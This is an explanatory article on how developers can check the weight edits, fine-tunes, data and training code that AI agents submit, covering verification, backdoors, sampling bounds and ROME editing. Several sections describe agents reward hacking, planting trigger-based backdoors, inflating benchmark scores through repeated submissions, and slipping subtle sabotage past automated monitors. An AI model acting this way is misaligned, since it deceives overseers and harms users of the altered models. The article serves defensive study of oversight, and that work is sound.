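# Checking the changes AI systems propose to other models' weights and training

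## What has to be checked when an AI changes a model

AI systems now help build other AI systems by writing training code, producing and filtering training data, fine-tuning models and editing models' weights directly. A developer who receives such work has to check whether it does what the AI system claims and whether it does anything else. Here, a proposed change is any alteration to a model's weights, training data, reward, training code or architecture that an AI system submits for acceptance. The claimed effect is what the AI system says the change does, stated so that someone can test it. A side effect is any difference in the changed model's behaviour that the AI system did not claim, whether or not anybody intended it.

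### An imagined case

Suppose a company has a small language model that is bad at function calling, which means answering a request by issuing a structured command to another program. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lima, the model should produce the name of a weather function with the right city and date, in a format the weather service accepts. The company gives the model, some computing time and a benchmark to an AI agent, a language model that works through long tasks with tools such as a command line. It tells the agent to raise the model's benchmark score. A day later, the agent returns an adapter, a dataset, a training script and a report. According to the report, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 62% to 81% and the model's other abilities did not change.

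A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers arranged in tables called matrices. The model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another with simple operations in between, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs come closer to given examples or earn a higher numerical reward. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards. Here, the agent fine-tuned the company's checkpoint.

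The agent left the original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to a weight matrix. If the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has a 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A. The changed model uses W + BA wherever the old one used W. The adapter holds 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W, so it takes little compute to train and is easy to send.

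The 81% may reflect better function calling, but it may also reflect reward hacking, which means raising a score in some way other than improving what it is meant to measure. For example, an agent that copied the benchmark's answers into its dataset would get a high score without improving the model.

### What a checker can read

An agent might submit an adapter or one of several other things, and a person can learn much more from reading some of these than others.

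| Proposed change | What a person can read | What reading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit (a direct calculated alteration of chosen weights, without ordinary training) | The code behind the calculation; the place and size of the edit | What the new values do |
| Fine-tune | The script, the data, the training logs | What the model learned besides the intended lesson |
| New training data | Every example, given enough time | The joint effect of examples that look harmless singly |
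| New reward | The scoring program, or the instructions to a model that grades | Which shortcuts earn a high score |
| New training code | The whole code change | How the code behaves with real data over a long run |
| New architecture | The code that defines the network | The behaviour of the freshly trained weights, which no longer match the old ones number for number |

The checker may also have logs of the training run, the checkpoints from before and after, and the agent's own report. The report is the claim being checked, so it cannot count as evidence. Logs are good evidence if the agent had no way to write or edit them. With both checkpoints, the checker can run any test on the old and new models and compare the results. The company in the function-calling case has the old checkpoint and can build the new one from the adapter, but it has no logs, so it cannot tell whether the script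 and dataset it received produced the adapter.

The number of changes to check is a separate difficulty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Each environment is a task with automatic scoring in which a model practises, so he had in effect a thousand new rewards, far more than he could have written himself.

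Code and weights are at opposite ends of the table because a diff, which lists the differences between two versions of a file, is much easier to interpret for code than for weights. If a code diff shows that the learning rate went from 0.00001 to 0.00002, a programmer knows what the learning rate is and can trace every place where the program uses it. A weight diff might show that the number in row 9, column 2,051 of a matrix went from 0 to 0.0037. That number has no documented meaning, and its effect depends on all the other weights and on the input.

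Two adapters can have no numbers in common and still yield the same model, apart from rounding. For any invertible 16 by 16 matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged. By reading the files, the company could find out whether the dataset contains benchmark questions and whether the script does anything odd. It would learn little about the adapter except which matrices the adapter alters and how strongly.

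### Supervising AIs that improve AIs

When GPT-4 was new, Quintin Pope, working with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, set out a research agenda on this problem called "supervising AIs improving AIs". Researchers will tend to use their best model to shape the training of the next one, which will then shape the one after. A small fault in the first model could grow with each round while people understand the result less and less. Pope divided improvements into algorithmic ones, such as a new architecture, optimizer or loss function, and data-driven ones, such as more data or better labels. He tentatively considered the data-driven kind riskier.

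Pope's main reason was that models get their behaviour mostly from their data. Replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with an older type of network may make a model worse at learning from its prompt, but it is hard to see why it would make the model more hostile to users. Pope called such influences "value neutral". He also expected existing alignment methods to keep working after most algorithmic changes. A model with a substitute for attention, the transformer's central operation, should still respond to training on human ratings, though perhaps only after some annoying tuning. His last reason was that language models were then far from human level at AI research but seemed at or above it on many simple data curation tasks.

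In one of his examples, a data-driven change goes wrong without anyone intending it. A model cleans the text that its successor will learn from, partly by removing whatever it judges factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group, it will tend to keep hostile texts about them and drop favourable ones. The successor learns a stronger bias and does the next round of cleaning. A person reading the deletions one at a time might not object to any of them.

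The argument from timing no longer holds, since AI systems now do a good share of AI research proper. The argument from value neutrality still looks sound for a new optimizer or a faster form of attention, but it is weak for training code in general. Training code determines which files the run loads, how much weight each example gets and how the program computes the reward, so changing a single line can have the same effect as poisoning a dataset. The remaining support for Pope's ranking is that a reviewer has some chance of spotting that line, whereas what a model learns from a hundred thousand examples may not be visible in any of them.

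### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began publishing figures on AI's role in its own AI research and development in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, according to the Reuters account in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In February that share was under 1%. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and no part that Anthropic measured runs fully autonomously.

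*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. One step below full autonomy on that scale, the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. The 26% in the title is therefore Claude's estimate of its own share of the work, and it covers all kinds of research and development, not just changes to models.

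Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the step from collaborating to leading matters because an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A person who did not choose the experiment has less idea of what the result should look like.

More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check these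 findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Human review has not kept pace. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to IT之家, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. The monitors look for dangerous actions, but an agent can train an adapter that makes a model slightly worse at medical questions without taking any.

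Toner and colleagues expected automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can follow and to leave less time for reviewing them, while competition pushed companies to move fast anyway. The workshop participants disagreed about how far this would go. Some expected hard-to-automate tasks to keep people closely involved, while others thought improvements could compound until human understanding of the process fell towards zero. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI developing its own successors, and overseeing it would have to include some way of checking the changes.

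### Mistakes, reward hacking and tampering

The company's adapter could be bad because of an honest mistake, reward hacking or deliberate tampering, and no single check will catch all three.

The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as testing the original model with the wrong prompt format and recording 62% where a proper test would have given 75%. Most of the reported gain would then be an artefact. Such an error isn't designed to escape notice, so anyone who measures both models again will probably find it, provided they write their own evaluation instead of rerunning the agent's. AI can do part of this work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on it in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later.

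Rerunning a benchmark won't reveal reward hacking. If the benchmark's answers are in the training data, even a careful rerun will give 81% again. The company needs a held-out test, meaning test data that the submitter has neither seen nor received a score on. This test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because if the company reports the score to the agent and invites another attempt, the agent can start tuning to that test as well.

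A tamperer chooses a fault that the expected tests will miss. The usual example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The adapter might make the model call functions correctly unless a request names a certain supplier, in which case the model adds a payment that nobody ordered. A held-out test of ordinary requests would almost certainly not include that supplier's name.

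The tamperer could be an outsider or the agent itself. Pope points to work in which outside attackers manipulated training data so that a code model would insert specific vulnerabilities when it worked on particular projects. An agent that gathers its own data is exposed to the same attack. Several people at the workshop also raised the possibility that AI systems with unwanted goals could use automated research to pursue them, which Toner and colleagues label as more speculative. Such goals might arise by accident in training, or someone might cultivate them on purpose.

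To detect tampering, a checker needs things the submitter does not control, such as independent records of the run, knowledge of where the data came from, or a way to examine the model's internals. Retraining from the submitted script and dataset could expose an adapter that did not come from that dataset, but if the backdoor is in the dataset, retraining will reproduce it.

### The claim and everything else

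Checking that a change does what the agent claims is much easier than checking that it does nothing more. To test the claim, the company can collect a few hundred new function-calling requests, decide on the correct command for each, run both models and compare their scores. The claim determines which inputs matter and what counts as success.

The claim that a change does what was intended and "nothing more" covers every input the model could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just twenty tokens. A single bad output can refute the claim, but testing can't confirm it because nearly all inputs remain untried. Ordinary software has the same problem in principle, but a reviewer can often show that a new function runs only when some other part of the program calls it. An adapter is applied to every input. The model multiplies by W + BA whether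 the user asks about the weather in Lima or the dose of a medicine, and the adapter leaves a calculation exactly the same only where A turns the incoming numbers into zeros.

Taken literally, then, "nothing more" is false of almost any fine-tune, because fine-tuning shifts probabilities a little nearly everywhere. The company wants to know that there are no side effects it would mind, but nobody can list all of those in advance. Pope criticized the standard practice of his time for this problem. It relied on fixed sets of prompts, each measuring one trait, such as the tendency to write toxic text, so it worked only for traits somebody had thought of.

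He proposed instead to sample many conversations from the old and the new model, sort them into clusters by content, have another model label the clusters, and check whether the old or the new model had produced most of each one. If 90% of a cluster labeled "positive statements about geese" came from the fine-tuned model, the training had probably changed what the model says about geese. On the function-calling adapter, this method might reveal a side effect that nobody had thought to check for, such as answering small talk with commands. It would miss the backdoor unless one of the sampled conversations mentioned the supplier.

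## Theory: what proofs and samples can establish about a changed model

Sampling conversations leaves nearly all possible inputs untested. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, and researchers have found ways to prove limits on how much two neural networks differ. These proofs have so far worked only for networks much smaller than language models, so anyone checking a language model has to rely on samples.

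### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification tries to prove that two similar networks give nearly the same output for every input in some region. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built an early tool for this, *ReluDiff*. Given an old network f, a new network f′, a region of inputs X and a small number ε, the tool tries to prove that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X. They had compression in mind, where an engineer rounds a network's weights to save memory and wants to know that its outputs barely change.

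Computing the range of each network's output and subtracting one range from the other gives far too loose a bound on how much the networks differ. For example, if f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1, the outputs range over ±2.1 and ±2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference never exceeds 0.1, because both functions receive the same x. Existing verifiers failed even when the two networks were identical. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, ran out of time after several hours, and another, DeepPoly, could not finish the proof, while ReluDiff needed less than a second.

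ReluDiff tracks the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. For a connection whose weight changes from w to w′, the rule is:

difference passed on = (difference so far) × w′ + (old value) × (w′ − w)

The tool adds these up over all the connections into a neuron. For a LoRA adapter, the matrix of differences w′ − w is the product BA.

Paulsen and colleagues give an example of a network whose first layer has two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of two inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The new network uses the old weights rounded to whole numbers. The input x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and x₂ lies between 1 and 5.

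| | Old sum | New sum | Difference before ReLU | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.1x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

Neuron 2's sum is positive in both networks for every input, so the ReLU does not change the difference between the two sums. Neuron 1's sum can be positive or negative. If it is negative in both networks, both outputs are zero, so the range of their difference now starts at 0.

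Suppose both networks output neuron 1 minus neuron 2. The difference between the networks' outputs then lies between 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. These limits are exact, since the inputs (4, 5) and (6, 5) reach them. Subtracting the two networks' separate output ranges would give −14.9 to 16.6.

In a real network, many neurons can have either sign, and each one loosens the bound somewhat. If the final range is too wide, the tool splits the input region and tries again on the pieces. For one property of a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff checked about 66,000 pieces and ReluVal more than 66 million.

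Later tools reduce the slack. *NeuroDiff* (2020) keeps a formula in terms of the inputs in places where ReluDiff falls back on plain numbers. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presented VeryDiff, which writes every neuron's value as a fixed number plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Both networks use the same unknowns, so whatever they have in common cancels when their values are subtracted, just as 2.1x − 2x leaves 0.1x.

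The largest network in these experiments classifies handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Paulsen and colleagues compared it with a copy whose weights they had reduced from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved all 100 cases when three pixels could take any value. When every pixel could vary by three shades of grey, it proved 22 and timed out on the other 78. The largest network tested with VeryDiff has three hidden layers of the same size.

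Proofs that cover a larger region of inputs are limited to smaller networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to the related problem of checking whether one network treats similar inputs alike across its whole input space. The adapted method worked on networks of about 500 neurons, compared with 15 in earlier work.

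Better engineering will help, but Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same top answer is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Tracking differences also helps less as the weights move further apart. Retraining usually changes some of a network's answers, in which case the old and new networks can't be proved equivalent. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest proving a weaker property, that the new network agrees with the old one wherever the old one was confident. On networks that classify particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 cases and a leading general-purpose verifier proved it in 18.

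### Why language models are out of reach

Size is one obstacle. The digit classifier has about four million weights, and a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in a language model has about four times as many.

Attention also widens the ranges quickly, because it multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another, and both are uncertain. The rule above keeps the ranges fairly tight because it multiplies an uncertain value by a known weight. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

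Text is also an awkward region to verify because the set of all texts up to some length lacks the simple box shape of a range of pixel brightness. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try a number of texts proportional to the size of the whole set.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closest to differential verification inside a language model. For single layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they bounded the difference between the layer's computation and that of a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. The bounds held over a region of inputs that covered the ways of swapping words in a sentence for synonyms. They grew looser in later layers, and attacks confirmed that the real differences grew too. To cover the whole model, each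 layer's possible outputs would have to fall within the region proved for the next. For one layer in the middle, the region was about five times too small.

Other work proves properties of small parts of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts the few components that carry out a task, such as closing a quotation mark, then uses a solver to check them over a limited set of inputs. The extracted components repeatedly came close to matching the full model on data not used to extract them, but did not match it exactly.

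Even with a much faster verifier, the company with the function-calling adapter would not know what to prove. The adapter should change the output only for requests that call for a function, and there is no mathematical definition of which requests those are.

Proof is more practical when an agent claims that a code change makes no difference to what the model computes. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) is about checking that two programs implement the same model. It describes an earlier tool that proves that a plan for splitting training across many machines is equivalent to the original specification. Such a proof relies on the algebra of the two programs, so it holds for any weights. If the agent had submitted a faster attention routine instead of an adapter, the company could reasonably have asked for a proof.

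### The Gödel machine and its successors

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that would require a proof for every change to itself. His Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which scores how well things go. One part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine rewrites itself only after finding a proof that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The expected utility of continuing to search takes into account any better rewrites the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting for one would not be better.

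This guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function being right. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some useful rewrites have no proof, so the machine must skip them. The practical difficulty is worse for neural networks, because nobody can prove that a change to a large model is an improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the proof with a benchmark. A language model rewrites a coding agent's code, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. The system adds working versions to an archive, and later rewrites can start from those versions.

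In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement in which one model, the optimizer, edits the prompts, tools and workflow around another model while the weights of both stay fixed. When the optimizer could also rewrite its own prompts and tools but could not run a draft before submitting it, none of its later versions beat the starting point on the validation tasks. Once it could try a draft on a training task first, accuracy on separate test tasks reached 41%, up from 34% for the initial version. Each setting had only one optimization run, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Adding the full VERSE system to four published optimizers also improved all four.

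They also proved a limit on how reliably someone can choose a repair by rereading old evidence. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each needs a different repair. Let β measure how much the evidence expected under one cause overlaps with that expected under the other, from 0 (the evidence identifies the cause) to 1 (it looks the same either way). However carefully someone rereads the existing evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least λ(1 − λ)β². With equally likely causes and an overlap of 0.8, that is 16%. A new experiment can reduce the chance of error below this limit. The same limit applies to a person who judges a proposed change by rereading the agent's report.

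Tests, unlike proofs, don't guarantee that an accepted change is an improvement. A benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, with some random error, and doesn't measure side effects elsewhere. The risk of accepting a harmful change also grows over many rounds. If a test lets through 5% of harmful changes and an agent submits twenty of them, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A Gödel machine with correct axioms could make any number of changes without that risk.

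### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures described so far are accidental. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger negative result for deliberate tampering, in two versions that differ in how much the checker can see.

If the checker can only query the models, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient procedure, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, will find a single input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can feasibly forge without the secret key. Much of internet security depends on this assumption too. The checker could query both models for years and find no difference, while the person with the key could trigger the backdoor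 at will.

If the checker can also read the weights and the training data, the guarantee is much narrower. It covers only certain methods that compute random features from each input and train a simple model on them. With these methods, the tamperer can follow the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and interfere only with the random numbers. This version needs stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. The paper concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible".

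The proof establishes that undetectable backdoors exist, but most real backdoors could still be easy to find. A model that picks up a backdoor from poisoned examples through ordinary training was not built to hide it from every efficient test. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The company also has the adapter's weights, so the guarantee about queries alone does not settle whether it could detect a backdoor, and LoRA training is not one of the random-feature methods.

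A checker can also take control of something the tamperer needs, such as the choice of random numbers. If an attack depends on that choice, the checker can retrain with fresh numbers or ask for a cryptographic proof that the run used numbers the trainer did not choose.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that a checker can also sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function of the input, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The checker picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Even if x contains the trigger, neither query looks like x, so the backdoor is very unlikely to fire, though the checker never learns whether there was one.

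The defence works because the checker knows something about the correct answers, whatever the model computes. Versions exist for linear and polynomial functions and for another class with a suitable mathematical structure, but correct function calls do not follow a formula of that kind. The company could paraphrase each request before passing it to the model, which might break up a trigger that depends on exact wording, but the paraphrase would have to keep the supplier's name.

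### What a clean sample establishes

Without a proof, the checker can still put a number on what testing has ruled out. Suppose the changed model misbehaves on a fraction p of requests and the checker tries n requests at random. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

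For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 clean trials.

The 95% is a measure of the method's reliability over repeated samples. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty samples of size n would show no failures. The rule also assumes that the grader recognizes every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the company needs 60,000 trials instead of 30,000 to establish the same bound of one in 10,000. A low rate may still mean many failures, since one in 10,000 is a hundred a day at a million requests a day.

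A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the kind of requests in the sample. If one ordinary request in ten million contains the supplier's name that triggers the backdoor, a sample of 30,000 has a 0.3% chance of including the name even once. The sample will almost certainly show no failures, and the company can correctly report a failure rate below one in 10,000, but an attacker who sends only requests that name the supplier will see a failure rate of 100%.

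The company would need about 30 million random trials to have a 95% chance of including the trigger name. It would do better to write one request for each supplier. If it has 2,000 suppliers, it will find this backdoor in at most 2,000 trials, provided the trigger works every time. But someone must first suspect that supplier names matter, and if the trigger is instead a random string of eight letters and digits, no practical list will include it.

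For a single prompt, a checker can sometimes avoid sampling the model's responses by using its next-token probabilities to add up the probabilities of whole groups of responses. *BEAVER* (2025) does this with a tree of partial responses. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one and keeps a guaranteed bound on how likely the final response is to break a given rule. This catches even bad answers that the model would rarely give to that prompt, but it doesn't cover prompts that the checker left out.

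### Scoring many times on the same test

The rule of three and ordinary margins of error also assume that the test did not influence which model the checker receives. That assumption fails when an agent tries many versions on the test and submits the one with the best score.

If 100 models answer a test of 1,000 yes/no items by flipping a coin, each has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The best of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 4 points. So the best model will score around 54%, but its expected score on new items is still 50%. An agent that trains with many random seeds and reports only the highest score overstates the model's accuracy in the same way.

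Picking the best scorer inflates the score slowly: with 10,000 coin-flippers, the winner would be only about 6 points above chance. An agent that uses earlier scores to design its next attempt can inflate the score far more. Suppose it takes the 100 coin-flipping models, reverses every answer of those that scored below 50%, and lets all 100 vote on each item. Every model is now slightly better than chance on these items, by about 1.3 points on average, and voting combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%. With 1,000 models, the score would reach about 79%, although every model guesses at random. The agent can do this without seeing the correct answers, because it needs only each model's total score.

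In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and co-authors worked out how to slow the leak of information about a held-out test through repeated checks. The checker compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out test. If the two nearly agree, the checker returns only the training score, which reveals little about the held-out items. If they differ, the checker returns the held-out score with a little random noise added. For a test of n items, this raises the number of follow-up questions the checker can safely answer from roughly proportional to n to roughly proportional to n².

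Wang and colleagues use the same idea and bound the possible inflation by how much information their feedback reveals. After each round, they give the optimizer its validation accuracy and tell it which tasks its last edit fixed or broke, but they never show it the tasks. They warn that validation accuracy may still be too high, and they report final results on test tasks that were not used in the process.

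By this arithmetic, luck would explain at most about four points of the reported 19-point rise, from 62% to 81%, if the benchmark has 1,000 items and the agent kept the best of 100 equally good adapters. Leaked answers could explain the whole rise. The agent could also have produced it by using the scores from hundreds of earlier attempts to work out the answers. The company could measure each model's accuracy to within about three points by testing it on 1,000 new requests that the agent has never been scored on.

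## Experiments on direct weight edits and their side effects

Testing a changed model on new requests can show that an unrelated answer is different, but not why. The cause is easiest to study in direct weight edits, where the editor calculates the change to a matrix. A checker can then work out exactly how the matrix's output changes for any input vector, but needs experiments to find out how the changed output affects the rest of the model.

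### How ROME edits one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which replaces one fact in a language model by changing one matrix. For example, it can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls such facts. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, which process each token separately, had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name.

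ROME treats the second matrix of such a layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that reaches the matrix when the model reads a subject. The value is the vector Wk that the layer passes on. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the resulting keys. The average is k*.
2. Search numerically for an output vector v* that makes the model give the new answer. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
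3. Change W so that it turns k* into v*.

The last step uses this formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Ŵ is the new matrix, and v* − Wk* is the difference between the wanted value and the old one. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so every column of the matrix Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a multiple of Λ, which is what "rank one" means. C is the covariance of the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions are common among them. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the edit's effect along those directions. Ŵ changes the outputs for the sampled keys less, in total squared error, than any other matrix that maps k* to v*.

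Suppose W and C are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 1). The old value is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1), and the edit adds 1 to the bottom-left entry of W. The table shows the edit's effect on k* and three other keys.

| Key | Overlap with k* | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 1.24) |
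| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Nobody asked for a change to (0.6, 0.8), but its output moves by 0.6 of the intended change because its overlap with k* is 0.6. For any key k, the output moves by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

When C is the identity and the keys have length one, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. The side effect therefore grows with the overlap between the keys and with the size of the intended change. Later work on language models is consistent with this. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the spread of edits mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. *ChainEdit* (2025) cites earlier research in which facts with similar representations were more likely to change together.

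The rank-16 adapter in the function-calling case adds at most 16 such rank-one matrices to each weight matrix it alters. The company could run ordinary prompts through the old model, record the vectors that reach each of those weight matrices, and calculate how much the adapter would change each matrix's output. It might find large changes on questions about medicine, but it would still have to read the answers to learn whether they had become worse.

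A rank-one edit may also be detectable. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that its rank-one form can help identify which layer ROME changed, and that the altered matrix can help identify the kind of fact that was edited.

### What the standard scores measure

Researchers usually score an edit on three measures.

| Measure | What the tester checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
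| Efficacy | The new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt | Whether the model would actually write the new answer, and what it would write next |
| Paraphrase generalization | The same comparison on reworded prompts | Other facts that follow from the new one |
| Locality, or specificity | Answers about other subjects stay as they were | Every subject and ability outside the test list |

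An edit can pass the efficacy test if the new answer has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, even though the model will almost always write something else.

Locality scores depend heavily on which other subjects the tester picks. On the existing zsRE benchmark, Meng and colleagues checked one unrelated fact after each edit. The unedited model got 24.2% of these right, and models edited with seven different methods got between 23.2% and 24.9%. This test could not distinguish a careful edit from a clumsy one, because a randomly chosen fact is unlikely to be closely related to the edited one.

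"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editors to insert, with test prompts about similar subjects. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. Before editing, GPT-2 XL rated the correct answer more likely than the false one on 78.1% of the prompts about similar subjects. This fell to 75.4% after a ROME edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement, though both methods always made the model rate the inserted answer more likely than the true one. When two other editing methods were used to insert the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist.

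Fifteen volunteers who read text from edited models rated ROME's output as somewhat less fluent than that of constrained fine-tuning. The automatic fluency score had not shown this loss.

### Facts that should change too

Locality tests count an unchanged answer as a success, but some answers ought to change. For example, a model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should also say that it is in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. For each edit, it tests whether related answers change as they should and whether other answers stay the same.

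Prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. A simple method that puts the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tested a possible way to predict which related facts will change along with an edited one. For each pair of facts, the method compares the directions in which training would push the weights. A good predictor would help a checker find the related facts likely to change, but someone would still have to decide which changes are wanted. For example, if an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, someone must decide whether the model should also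 change its account of the 1962 World's Fair, for which Seattle built the tower.

### Scores under realistic generation

Efficacy scores near 100% can overstate how well single-fact edits work in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, inserted the right answers with six editing methods, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Llama-2-7b-chat then answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with about 96% on the usual editing tests. The two kinds of test differ in four ways.

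| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question used for the edit | The question with task instructions |
| Generation | The tester supplies the correct earlier tokens | The model continues from its own output |
| Length | The tester cuts the answer to the correct length | The model writes until it stops |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | Another model judges the whole answer |

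Teacher forcing means giving the model the correct preceding tokens when scoring each token of an answer. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester gives the model "Wilhelm" before scoring "Conrad", even if the model would have started with a different name. This hides how one early mistake leads to others.

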